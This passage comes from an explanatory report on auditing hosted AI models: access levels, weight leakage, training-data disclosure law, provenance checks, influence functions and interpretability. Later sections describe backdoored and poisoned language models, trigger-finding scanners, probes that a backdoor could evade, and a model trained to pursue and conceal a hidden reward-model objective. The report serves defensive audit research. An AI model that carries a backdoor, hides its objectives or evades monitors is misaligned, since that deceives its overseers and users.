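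Outside-the-box access reveals problems that querying the model would not. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Poisoned documents that look harmless would be much harder to spot.

The paper surveys techniques and argues for using them, but it doesn't measure how many more flaws auditors find with deeper access. Publications also define the access levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put fine-tuning on an auditor's own data under grey-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it as outside-the-box access. An audit report that mentions only "white-box access" therefore doesn't tell readers whether the auditors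 could fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state their access and methods, since a clean result means little without that information.

### How to give access without leaks

A developer may have spent a lot of money producing a model's weights, and a thief could copy them as a single file. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal ways to give auditors access to the model without the developer losing control of the weights.

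The technical approach is to give auditors an interface for sending instructions while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could also develop their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests for the developer to run on the real model and data.

Such an interface needs careful design, because harmless-looking numbers can reveal secrets. If an auditor knows that an activation is 2 and that its product with a weight is 0.026, she can work out that the weight is 0.013. With enough such pairs, she could reconstruct the model.

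Output scores can leak information too. The last step of the transformer described earlier turns 4,096 numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so every possible list of scores is a combination of the same 4,096 basic lists. Someone who collects 5,000 full lists can calculate that only 4,096 of them are independent, which reveals the network's width. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others as evidence that output probabilities can expose architectural details in this way.

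Withholding all such numbers would rule out most white-box techniques, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate. They regard designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem.

The physical approach is to bring auditors to the developer's premises and let them work on its machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, using more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site access costs more than remote access, but auditors can work more freely.

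The legal approach borrows from financial auditing, which uses confidentiality clauses, written terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. They admit that auditors might have less reason than employees to follow the rules unless those rules have legal backing.

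Charnock and colleagues add some routine precautions, such as accounts that expire and logs of every file an auditor opens. They are more cautious about cryptographic tools that would let auditors run tests without seeing sensitive material, because these are still too inefficient for very large models. They think developers can probably manage the risks of deeper access with methods that other industries already use.

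### Black-box access as the minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) examine which kinds of access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its design without the weights) and the trained model.

Cen and Alur argue that only the trained model provides conclusive evidence about the system people will use. The same data can produce models that behave very differently, depending on factors such as the design and the random starting weights. Models that share a training procedure or skeleton can also differ this much. An auditor who studies only the data, procedure or skeleton can find warning signs but can't determine how the finished model behaves. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the weights can also inspect every part.

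They conclude that auditors should always get at least black-box access. It reveals less about trade secrets than the alternatives, and it lets auditors test a model before release and in situations that haven't yet arisen. The same test also works on models with different designs, so it is easy to standardise and repeat.

Cen and Alur say that black-box access isn't always enough because it can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it.

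To decide when an auditor needs more, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Let f be the system and g(f) the amount by which it exceeds the permitted limit, so the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. The auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

Suppose the bank would tolerate one leak per 1,000 ordinary invoices:

g(f) = leak rate − 0.001

If the auditor presumes that the assistant does not comply, 3,000 clean invoices are enough to change her mind under the 3/n rule. Black-box access is sufficient here if she draws the invoices at random from those the bank will receive.

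The bank's actual claim covers every document. It has the form of the "maximum loss" in one of Cen and Alur's examples:

g(f) = the largest value of L(x) over all documents x

where L(x) is 1 if document x causes a leak and 0 if it doesn't. A single leak disproves this claim, and black-box access may be enough to find one, but clean tests can't prove it. The auditor needs either an assumption that connects the untested documents to the tested ones, or another kind of evidence, such as code that keeps the records away from the model.

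The presumption also affects what the developer will provide. If the auditor presumes compliance and the law requires no disclosure, the developer does best by providing as little as possible, whereas a presumption of non-compliance gives the developer a reason to provide evidence. Cen and Alur criticise New York City's law on automated hiring tools for requiring "statistically significant" bias audits without saying which presumption applies. A significant result can only overturn a presumption, so an auditor who presumes that a tool is fair can never obtain a significant result showing that the tool is fair.

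### Where the two papers agree and disagree

Both papers hold that auditors need to query the model but that queries alone are sometimes not enough. Casper and colleagues state that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, and Cen and Alur's framework implies the same. Cen and Alur cite the earlier paper when they acknowledge that deeper access can reveal more about how to correct a fault.

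Researchers disagree about the value of an audit with only black-box access. Cen and Alur consider it a workable standard that auditors can apply to many systems, and they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues fear that such audits will do harm by making the public trust systems that nobody has examined properly. They also worry that regulators will adopt black-box access as the norm simply because auditors are used to it.

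Much of this disagreement arises because the papers address different claims. Cen and Alur's main example is a hiring tool, where the legal question is about selection rates, which an auditor can estimate from outputs. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with rare failures such as backdoors and jailbreaks. Their argument fits the bank's claim better, although white-box access wouldn't prove that claim either.

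There is also a factual dispute about whether black-box results can be trusted. Cen and Alur write that such results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is too strong for a hosted model, since the host could answer an auditor's queries with a different version from the one its customers use. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Cen and Alur leave protection against manipulation to future work. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested the question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) and found that deeper access helps little with fairness audits but a lot with detecting manipulated answers.

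### What developers have granted since 2024

Casper and colleagues wrote that every outside audit they knew of for a leading model had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Charnock and colleagues report that by January 2026 some evaluators could read a model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before its answer, and some had more time than before. But access was still inconsistent. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

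*Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month, cites tests by the US and UK governments' AI institutes and pilots with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research as examples of deeper access. But it describes access to model internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited".

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that they believe match the code's different standards. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information, and the highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so the levels fit a security audit imperfectly. At the lowest level, for instance, evaluators learn which topics and sources the developer excluded from the training data. An auditor looking for poisoned data would need to know which contractors supplied data and have a controlled way to query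 the datasets, but evaluators get these only at the highest level.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish, though Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but considered them short of the employee-level access OpenAI had pledged.

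These arrangements are for evaluators who have an agreement with the developer. The bank's auditor has no such agreement, so she can still only query the model and read what the host and its evaluators choose to publish.

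## What do developers disclose about data and training, and can it be checked?

Developers publish less about their training data than about almost anything else, and outsiders can verify little of what they do publish. New laws and guidelines call for more disclosure, and researchers have worked out ways to check a developer's records. But most of these checks need the developer's cooperation, and a developer could pass all of them even if its model were poisoned.

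### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information, such as the size of the training data, and a company earns a point for disclosing it. The average score was about 40, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

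The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same, and several of the revised ones were stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers had to gather public information themselves. This probably lowered the average, since companies that wrote their own reports in 2024 often revealed new facts in them. But part of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

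Training data was among the least disclosed subjects in all three editions. In 2025, companies averaged 15% for disclosing their data's basic properties, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored zero. The average was 31% for disclosing how they acquired their data, and only IBM named the sources of the data it licensed.

Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Although all the companies face similar pressures, IBM earned every point for disclosing its data, computing and other inputs, while Midjourney and the French company Mistral earned none. The researchers conclude that a company's own choices matter a great deal.

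All 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, but six, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no procedure for numbering and retiring versions. A bank needs to know that procedure if it wants to keep its assistant on one version of a hosted model.

The Index measures how much a company discloses, so a company could score well with claims that nobody has verified. For most kinds of training data, the indicators ask only for the five largest sources, so a small contractor who supplied poisoned examples would not appear. The latest edition appears to be the one published in December 2025. It covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so it is weak evidence about the model the bank rents now.

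### What the law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, requires a provider to identify the model, give the size of the data in broad ranges and describe each type of source, including public datasets, licensed data, web pages, users' data and text from other models. For web pages, the provider lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it took from them, though small companies have a lighter rule. The provider also describes how it respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

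The summary is meant for copyright holders and the general public, and under the Act's preamble it should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed. An auditor could learn from it that a developer trained on posts from a particular forum, but not which posts, who wrote them or what the filters removed. It also wouldn't show who wrote each fine-tuning example, or whether anyone altered a dataset before the developer received it.

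California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted work. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the law sets no standard format and assigns no agency to enforce it. They expect enforcement to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking transparency rules. The Commission's power to fine providers over the training data summary began in August 2026.

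### What goes into an AI bill of materials

Auditors of ordinary software ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the software's components. An AI bill of materials, sometimes called an "SBOM for AI", extends this list to models and datasets, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for such a document. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in the other six countries issued it jointly, in collaboration with the European Commission. They sorted the elements into seven groups:

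| Group | Examples of what it records | What the bank's auditor still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | Author, date, software used to make it, author's signature | Whether the entries are true |
| Whole system | Components, outside services, how data flow between them | Whether a supplier's text can redirect those flows |
| Models | Maker, version, earlier models it came from, hash of the weights | What the weights make the model do |
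| Datasets | Origin, collection method, processing, labelling, hash | Whether anyone altered the data before the hash |
| Infrastructure | Software libraries, firmware, a link to a list of hardware | Whether a listed library has a flaw that nobody has reported |
| Security | Safeguards such as prompt injection filters, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities | How often the safeguards fail |
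| Performance | Security test results, uptime | How the model responds to attacks outside the tests |

This is much closer to what an auditor needs than the EU summary is. The dataset entries, for example, cover where the data came from, how they were processed and labelled, and how any model-generated text was produced.

The AI elements are voluntary and add to those for ordinary software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. The French agency ANSSI expects the AI elements to change as the technology does, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

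The list's author may also lack some of the information the list calls for. If the author has no access to a model's file, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises marking the file's hash as unknown. The bank would have to do this for its hosted model unless the host supplied the hash, which the bank could not check.

The agencies say that a list is not enough to secure a supply chain, and that companies need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. A scanner looks up each component in databases of known flaws. This works well for software packages, because their flaws are usually reported and tied to particular versions. But if a certain style of invoice defeats the host's model, the databases may have no record of it.

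### Three fallacies about disclosure

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on training data make three mistakes, and they use the history of US food labels to show how disclosure can fail.

The first mistake, called the specification gap, is that lawmakers often want one thing and require companies to disclose another. For instance, someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her medical history needs a way to ask whether a given document is in the training data. No current law requires developers to offer one, and a general statement that the data include personal information doesn't answer her question.

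The paper's main table lists the minimum disclosure needed for aims such as privacy and copyright protection, but it omits protection against data poisoning. By the same method, that aim would require at least access to the full dataset and records of who supplied each part. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to give these to auditors.

The enforcement gap concerns what happens when a company discloses nothing or something false. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but food-labeling agencies later gave up random testing. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to be even harder for AI, because few agencies employ people who could check a claim about training data, and many such claims are too general to check by querying the model. Honest disclosure can also be expensive,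 since a developer that admits to training on copyrighted books may face a lawsuit costing far more than a $2,500 penalty.

Even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem the paper calls the impact gap. Readers may not understand them, or every competing product may have the same fault. Companies may also comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States required labels to mention sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because a company was less likely to get into trouble for reporting too much than too little.

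The impact gap is less of a problem for an auditor than for the public, because she can understand a technical disclosure and the bank can refuse to rent a model if the answers are poor. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for intermediaries who can interpret them. The Index also provides some evidence that asking companies for information can lead them to disclose it, even when no law requires them to. Companies that took part in 2024 published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and in 2025 some described for the first time how they protect their weights from theft. But after three rounds of requests, companies still disclosed little about their training data.

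The enforcement gap is the most serious of the three for the bank. An unverified summary is another claim the auditor has to check, and she would need a way to test it against the developer's records.

### Signed models and secure hardware

Digital signatures are the simplest way to protect a record. The developer calculates a hash of the weights file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and use the developer's public key to confirm that the file is the one the developer signed.

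An attestation applies the same technique to a statement about how someone made a file. A developer might sign a statement that weights with hash A came from running program B on a dataset with hash C. If the company that supplied the dataset had also signed hash C, an auditor could trace the dataset back to that company. If someone later swapped one of the files, its hash would no longer match the signed one.

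A signature doesn't show how a model behaves, because the hash calculation treats the weights as a string of bytes and never runs the network. A developer can therefore sign a model with a backdoor as easily as a clean one. A valid signature on an attestation proves only who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The statement may still be false, or the dataset with hash C may already have been poisoned when the supplier signed it.

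Secure hardware can make some statements harder to fake. Certain processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or change. When the program starts, the processor calculates a hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a key derived from a secret built into the chip. A remote customer can check this signature before sending any data.

If the host ran its model this way, the bank could pin it, because the processor could attest that the weights and filters matched those the auditor had tested. She would still have to trust the chip's maker, and the host's physical control of the machine would remain a weakness. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from up-to-date servers, including keys used for attestation.

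### Why training runs do not repeat exactly

The most direct check on a developer's training record would be to retrain the model on the same data and compare the weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls this unworkable, partly because it would cost as much as the original training. The weights also wouldn't match exactly, even if the developer had been honest.

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

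Real chips keep more digits, but in a training run many processors work at once and may combine their results in a different order each time. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they can grow over thousands of updates because each update starts from the weights the last one produced.

Engineers can make identical machines calculate in a fixed order, which usually slows them down, but different types of chip may still round differently. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got exact matches across several types of graphics processor by calculating with extra digits and recording how the first machine rounded its results. They demonstrated this on small models such as GPT-2. For large training runs, a verifier normally has to accept an approximate match.

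### Repeating part of a training run

Repeating a full training run is so expensive that researchers have proposed repeating only parts of it. Developers already save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the developer commit to its training data by publishing hashes, and that the verifier later choose which batches to check. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a similar scheme called proof of learning and notes that no version of it had a formal security guarantee at the time.

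Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed this into what they call proof of training data. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a single number, the seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
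3. It gives the verifier the data, the code and all the checkpoints.
4. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment between two checkpoints.
5. The verifier retrains any suspicious segments, and perhaps a few random ones, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

The first step makes it hard to invent a false training history afterwards. Changing a single bit of the data would change the seed and therefore the whole order of training, so the checkpoints would no longer match. The first step should also prevent a developer from hiding a backdoor in specially chosen starting weights.

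In the last step, let A be the checkpoint at the start of a segment, B the developer's checkpoint at the end, and B′ the weights that the verifier gets by retraining from A. The error is

error = distance(B′, B) ÷ average of distance(B′, A) and distance(B, A)

where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the weights. If both runs moved the weights a distance of 10 and ended 0.5 apart, the error would be 0.05. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a limit that allows for rounding. A low limit may lead to false accusations, and a high one leaves more room for cheating.

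The cheap tests rely on the fact that a network briefly fits the text it has just seen better than other text. For a document d, Choi and colleagues calculate

memorisation of d = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on d

This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the developer claims to have trained on document d. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the document or made up the checkpoint. Testing 1% of the data this way and checking the data order takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining of segments.

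The researchers tried to cheat their own system, mainly using a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and divided the run into 18 segments. The tests detected a history that joined two separate training runs, and another in which some checkpoints were averages of two others.

Undeclared data were harder to detect, because verifiers can't test whether a model has memorised text they don't know about. When Choi and colleagues added an extra 5% of computer code to one training segment, the model's weights changed more than usual, and retraining that segment confirmed the mismatch.

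A verifier without such a clue has to pick segments at random. If the developer had secretly added data to 9 of the 18 segments, repeating two would catch it about 76% of the time. If it had altered only one segment, the chance would fall to 11%.

Poisoning is even harder to catch this way. The 250 poisoned documents that worked for Souly and colleagues would make up less than 0.1% of one of these segments, even if they all fell in it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect such small additions or backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers often use in fine-tuning, because the network produces some of the data during training, so nobody can hash it in advance.

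Even a perfect version of the method would not detect the most likely kind of poisoning. A developer that unknowingly collected 250 poisoned documents would declare them with the rest of its data, and its record would pass every test. The auditor would have a trustworthy copy of the dataset but would still have to find the poisoned documents in it.

The verifier also has to see the developer's data, code and weights, and needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run. A government inspector might have all this, but a bank's auditor almost certainly wouldn't.

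### Tracing an output by matching text

Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly copies an account number into a reply to Harlow. The auditor may be able to trace that output back to the training data. The simplest way is to search the data for the same text.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, matches the output of the institute's own OLMo models to their training data. It first finds the longest stretches of an output that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the long, unusual ones, because a common phrase such as "in the United States" would match millions of documents. It then retrieves documents that contain them and ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the whole conversation.

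The training data for the largest of these models contained about 4.6 trillion tokens, but a search takes only seconds because the developers sorted every position in the data in advance by the text that follows it, like words in a dictionary. A search can then find a phrase in about 42 steps by repeatedly halving the list, since 2^42 is about 4.4 trillion. The sorting takes a lot of computation, but the developers do it only once for each dataset.

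OLMoTrace reliably finds exact matches, but a match doesn't show that the document caused the output, and its developers warn against assuming it does. The model may have learned the same phrase from many other documents. Shen and colleagues cite work by Ken Liu and others showing that a language model can reproduce a passage that was missing from its training data, apparently by stitching fragments together. A search for exact words also misses paraphrases and translations.

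Text matching can miss poisoned training data. A model with a backdoor that makes it produce gibberish doesn't have to repeat any of the gibberish it saw in training. If someone had used Phantom Transfer to give the model a preference for Reagan, a search for his name would not find short poisoned answers such as "59°". Matching works best when an auditor already knows the trigger phrase and can search for it directly.

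### Estimating influence

Influence functions aim to measure cause and effect. They estimate how an output would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. Statisticians have used them for decades, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The formula is

influence of z = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is the training document.
- f is a number that describes the output, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the leaked sentence.
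- ∇f is the list of slopes of f, one for each weight.
- ∇L(z) is the list of slopes of the loss on document z.
- H, the Hessian, is a square table that records how the slope of the average training loss for each weight changes as each weight moves.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of that table. It converts the document's push on the weights into the distance they would move before training settled again.
- The small T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up.

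A positive influence means that giving the document more weight would make the output more likely. To estimate the effect of removing the document from a set of N documents, the auditor divides the influence by N and reverses the sign.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model with a single weight θ on 100 numbers, using half the squared error as the loss. θ settles at their average, which is 5. One of the numbers is 25. If f is θ, then ∇f is 1. H is also 1, and the slope of the loss for the number 25 is 5 − 25 = −20, so the influence is 20. The formula predicts that removing this number would change θ to 5 − 20/100 = 4.8. The true average of the other 99 numbers is 475/99, or about 4.798.

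For a language model, the main obstacle is the size of H. With 7 billion weights, H would have 4.9 × 10^19 entries, far too many to store. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation that handles each layer separately, and applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights. They also needed the slopes for every document they wanted to test, and calculating these for a whole training set takes about as much computation as training on it again. One of their shortcuts was to choose candidate documents by how many words each shared with the text under study, which has some of the same weaknesses as text matching.

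The estimates are also less reliable for large networks than for the toy model. The formula assumes that training has settled at the lowest possible loss and that the change is small, but developers usually stop training a language model before it settles. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates for neural networks often poorly match the effect of removing an example and retraining the network. They argued that the estimates instead describe the effect of small changes that keep the network close to its current behaviour.

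Backdoors are also hard to trace because many documents train the model to do the same thing. If an attacker planted 250 documents, the backdoor would probably survive the removal of any one of them, so an accurate estimate of that document's influence could be close to zero. An investigator would do better to look for groups of similar documents that all make the bad output more likely.

Influence functions require the weights and the training data, so the bank would have to ask its host to run them. The host could use them to trace a specific sentence after a leak, but until then the auditor has no bad output to trace.

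## Can interpretability tools find behaviour that ordinary tests miss?

Auditors can look inside a network for signs of bad behaviour even when they have no bad output to trace. Researchers have tested this by planting a defect in a model and asking other people or software to find it. Tools that read the network's internal numbers sometimes found behaviour that ordinary questioning missed. But in the largest comparison discussed here, software that put many varied prompts to the model did better than those tools. In the best-known success, the training data probably helped more than looking inside the network.

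Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour. Its tools need the network's weights or activations, so the bank's auditor could use them only if the host gave her access or ran them for her. They appeal to her because they might reveal a hidden behaviour before anything triggers it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single activations are hard to read partly because of superposition, the overlap of many features in a shorter list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes the activations for one token, a list x of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and converts them into a much longer list f of feature strengths, perhaps a million of them, nearly all zero. It then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results. If x̂ is the rebuilt list, training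 lowers

loss = sum of (x − x̂)² + λ × sum of f

The first part is the reconstruction loss, which is large if the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The second is the sparsity loss, which penalises the autoencoder for every feature it uses. Feature strengths can't be negative, and λ sets how much weight the sparsity loss gets.

The three overlapping arrows from the earlier example show why the second part matters. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the network has stored feature B at strength 1, so that x = (−1/2, √3/2). Several explanations fit x perfectly because the three arrows add up to zero.

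| Explanation | Reconstruction loss | λ × sum of strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B at strength 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A at 1, B at 2, C at 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The sparsity loss is lower for the explanation that uses only B. The total loss is lowest with B at strength 0.95, so the penalty also makes features look slightly weaker than they are. If all three features occur together at equal strength, the stored numbers are zero and the autoencoder detects no features, because the network has lost the information.

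The features come out of training without labels, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and guess what they have in common.

Even a correct name for a feature doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a fixed trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Autoencoder features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain features in the list of numbers passed between layers did stop the switch. So if the bank's auditor found a feature that responds to instructions in invoices, she would still have to change that feature and check whether the model's replies changed.

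### Other ways to read activations

The logit lens, a simpler tool, takes the transformer's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and applies it to an earlier layer. This shows which tokens the network would predict if the calculation stopped there. If "account" scored highly halfway through but was missing from the final prediction, an auditor might want to know why.

A steering vector changes the activations instead of only reading them. To make one, researchers run the model on pairs of contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtract:

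v = activations for the honest answer − activations for the dishonest answer

Auditors average a steering vector, v, over many pairs of examples and add a multiple of it to the model's activations while it generates replies. If these replies mention something that the model's normal replies leave out, the auditor has something to investigate. But a steered model can also admit to things that aren't true.

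An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. This saves an auditor from interpreting thousands of features. But the oracle is also an opaque network, and its answers can be vague or wrong.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results into a single warning score. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Their reported AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when researchers trained them on general pairs of texts that did not contain the trigger. However, these were laboratory models, and an attacker who knows about a probe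 could train a backdoor to avoid it.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but researchers report that this text is becoming weaker evidence of what produced the answer.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A host that updates its model has both the old and new weights, so it can look for what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) proposes two ways to do this.

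The first method subtracts the model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards. It breaks the difference in each grid of weights into simple patterns and keeps only the largest one. If fine-tuning mainly taught the model one behaviour, the patterns kept should contain much of that behaviour and less of everything else that changed.

The second method compares the two models' predictions. Suppose an update raises the probability of a certain word from 0.01% to 0.5%. That is a fiftyfold increase, but an auditor who reads ordinary replies will probably never see the word. The method exaggerates such differences so that the word appears. It can also work without the old model, by comparing against a model with safety instructions in its prompt.

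Both methods did much better than earlier ones on models that had learned a hidden behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations, the first method was hardly better than the baseline. Comparing versions would help the bank check each new one from the host, but it would be much less useful against a backdoor from pretraining, which would probably be in both versions.

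### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Nobody could find a long trigger by trying every phrase, but a backdoored model may supply most of the answer. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft released research on in February 2026. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does, and it works in three steps:

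1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the poisoned training data, with the trigger in them.
2. It collects short strings that recur in these outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer candidates.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.

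The scanner scores three reactions. With a real trigger, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt gives them little attention. The scanner therefore calculates

attention score = average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens

and treats a low score as suspicious. The output also becomes more predictable, which the scanner measures with entropy:

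entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all possible outputs)

A model that is equally likely to give any of 1,000 replies has an entropy of about 10 bits. If a trigger forces it to give one fixed reply, the entropy falls to zero. The scanner also checks how much a candidate trigger changes the model's output.

Approximate triggers often work too. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this way, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, although some other models responded much less to partial triggers.

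*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is impressive for a method that starts with no information about the backdoor, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 20%.

Microsoft's own summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), states that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that leaked customer records would be harder to detect because it would produce different text for each customer. The researchers also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning models with up to 14 billion weights, rather than by hiding 250 documents in pretraining data.

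Triggers that depend on meaning may be even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main assumption on a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one concerned Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test covered only free sampling, not Microsoft's full procedure, so it doesn't prove that the scanner would fail. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer meaning-based triggers, such as the year being 2028, from a known bad action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

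*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) suggests that some triggers can be found without running the model. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary from the weights alone. In tests on two models that are tiny by current standards, the top-scoring token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat the method. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model's weights, but no longer in the overall ranking, so an auditor would have to know which part to check.

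These successes don't contradict the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, because nobody had designed these models' weights to leave no trace.

### The 2025 auditing game

A scanner looks for one kind of defect, but an auditor often doesn't know what kind to expect. In an auditing game, one group plants a defect in a model, and other groups try to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game, which was run at Anthropic.

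The researchers planted a defect involving reward models, the networks that score answers in place of human judges during reinforcement learning. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that reported these errors as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

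The model also exploited the other five, along with new errors described only in news articles in its prompt. It had therefore learned a tendency more general than the 47 habits, which was to do whatever reward models favour according to the text it had read. Marks and colleagues call this a hidden objective because they had also trained the model not to admit it.

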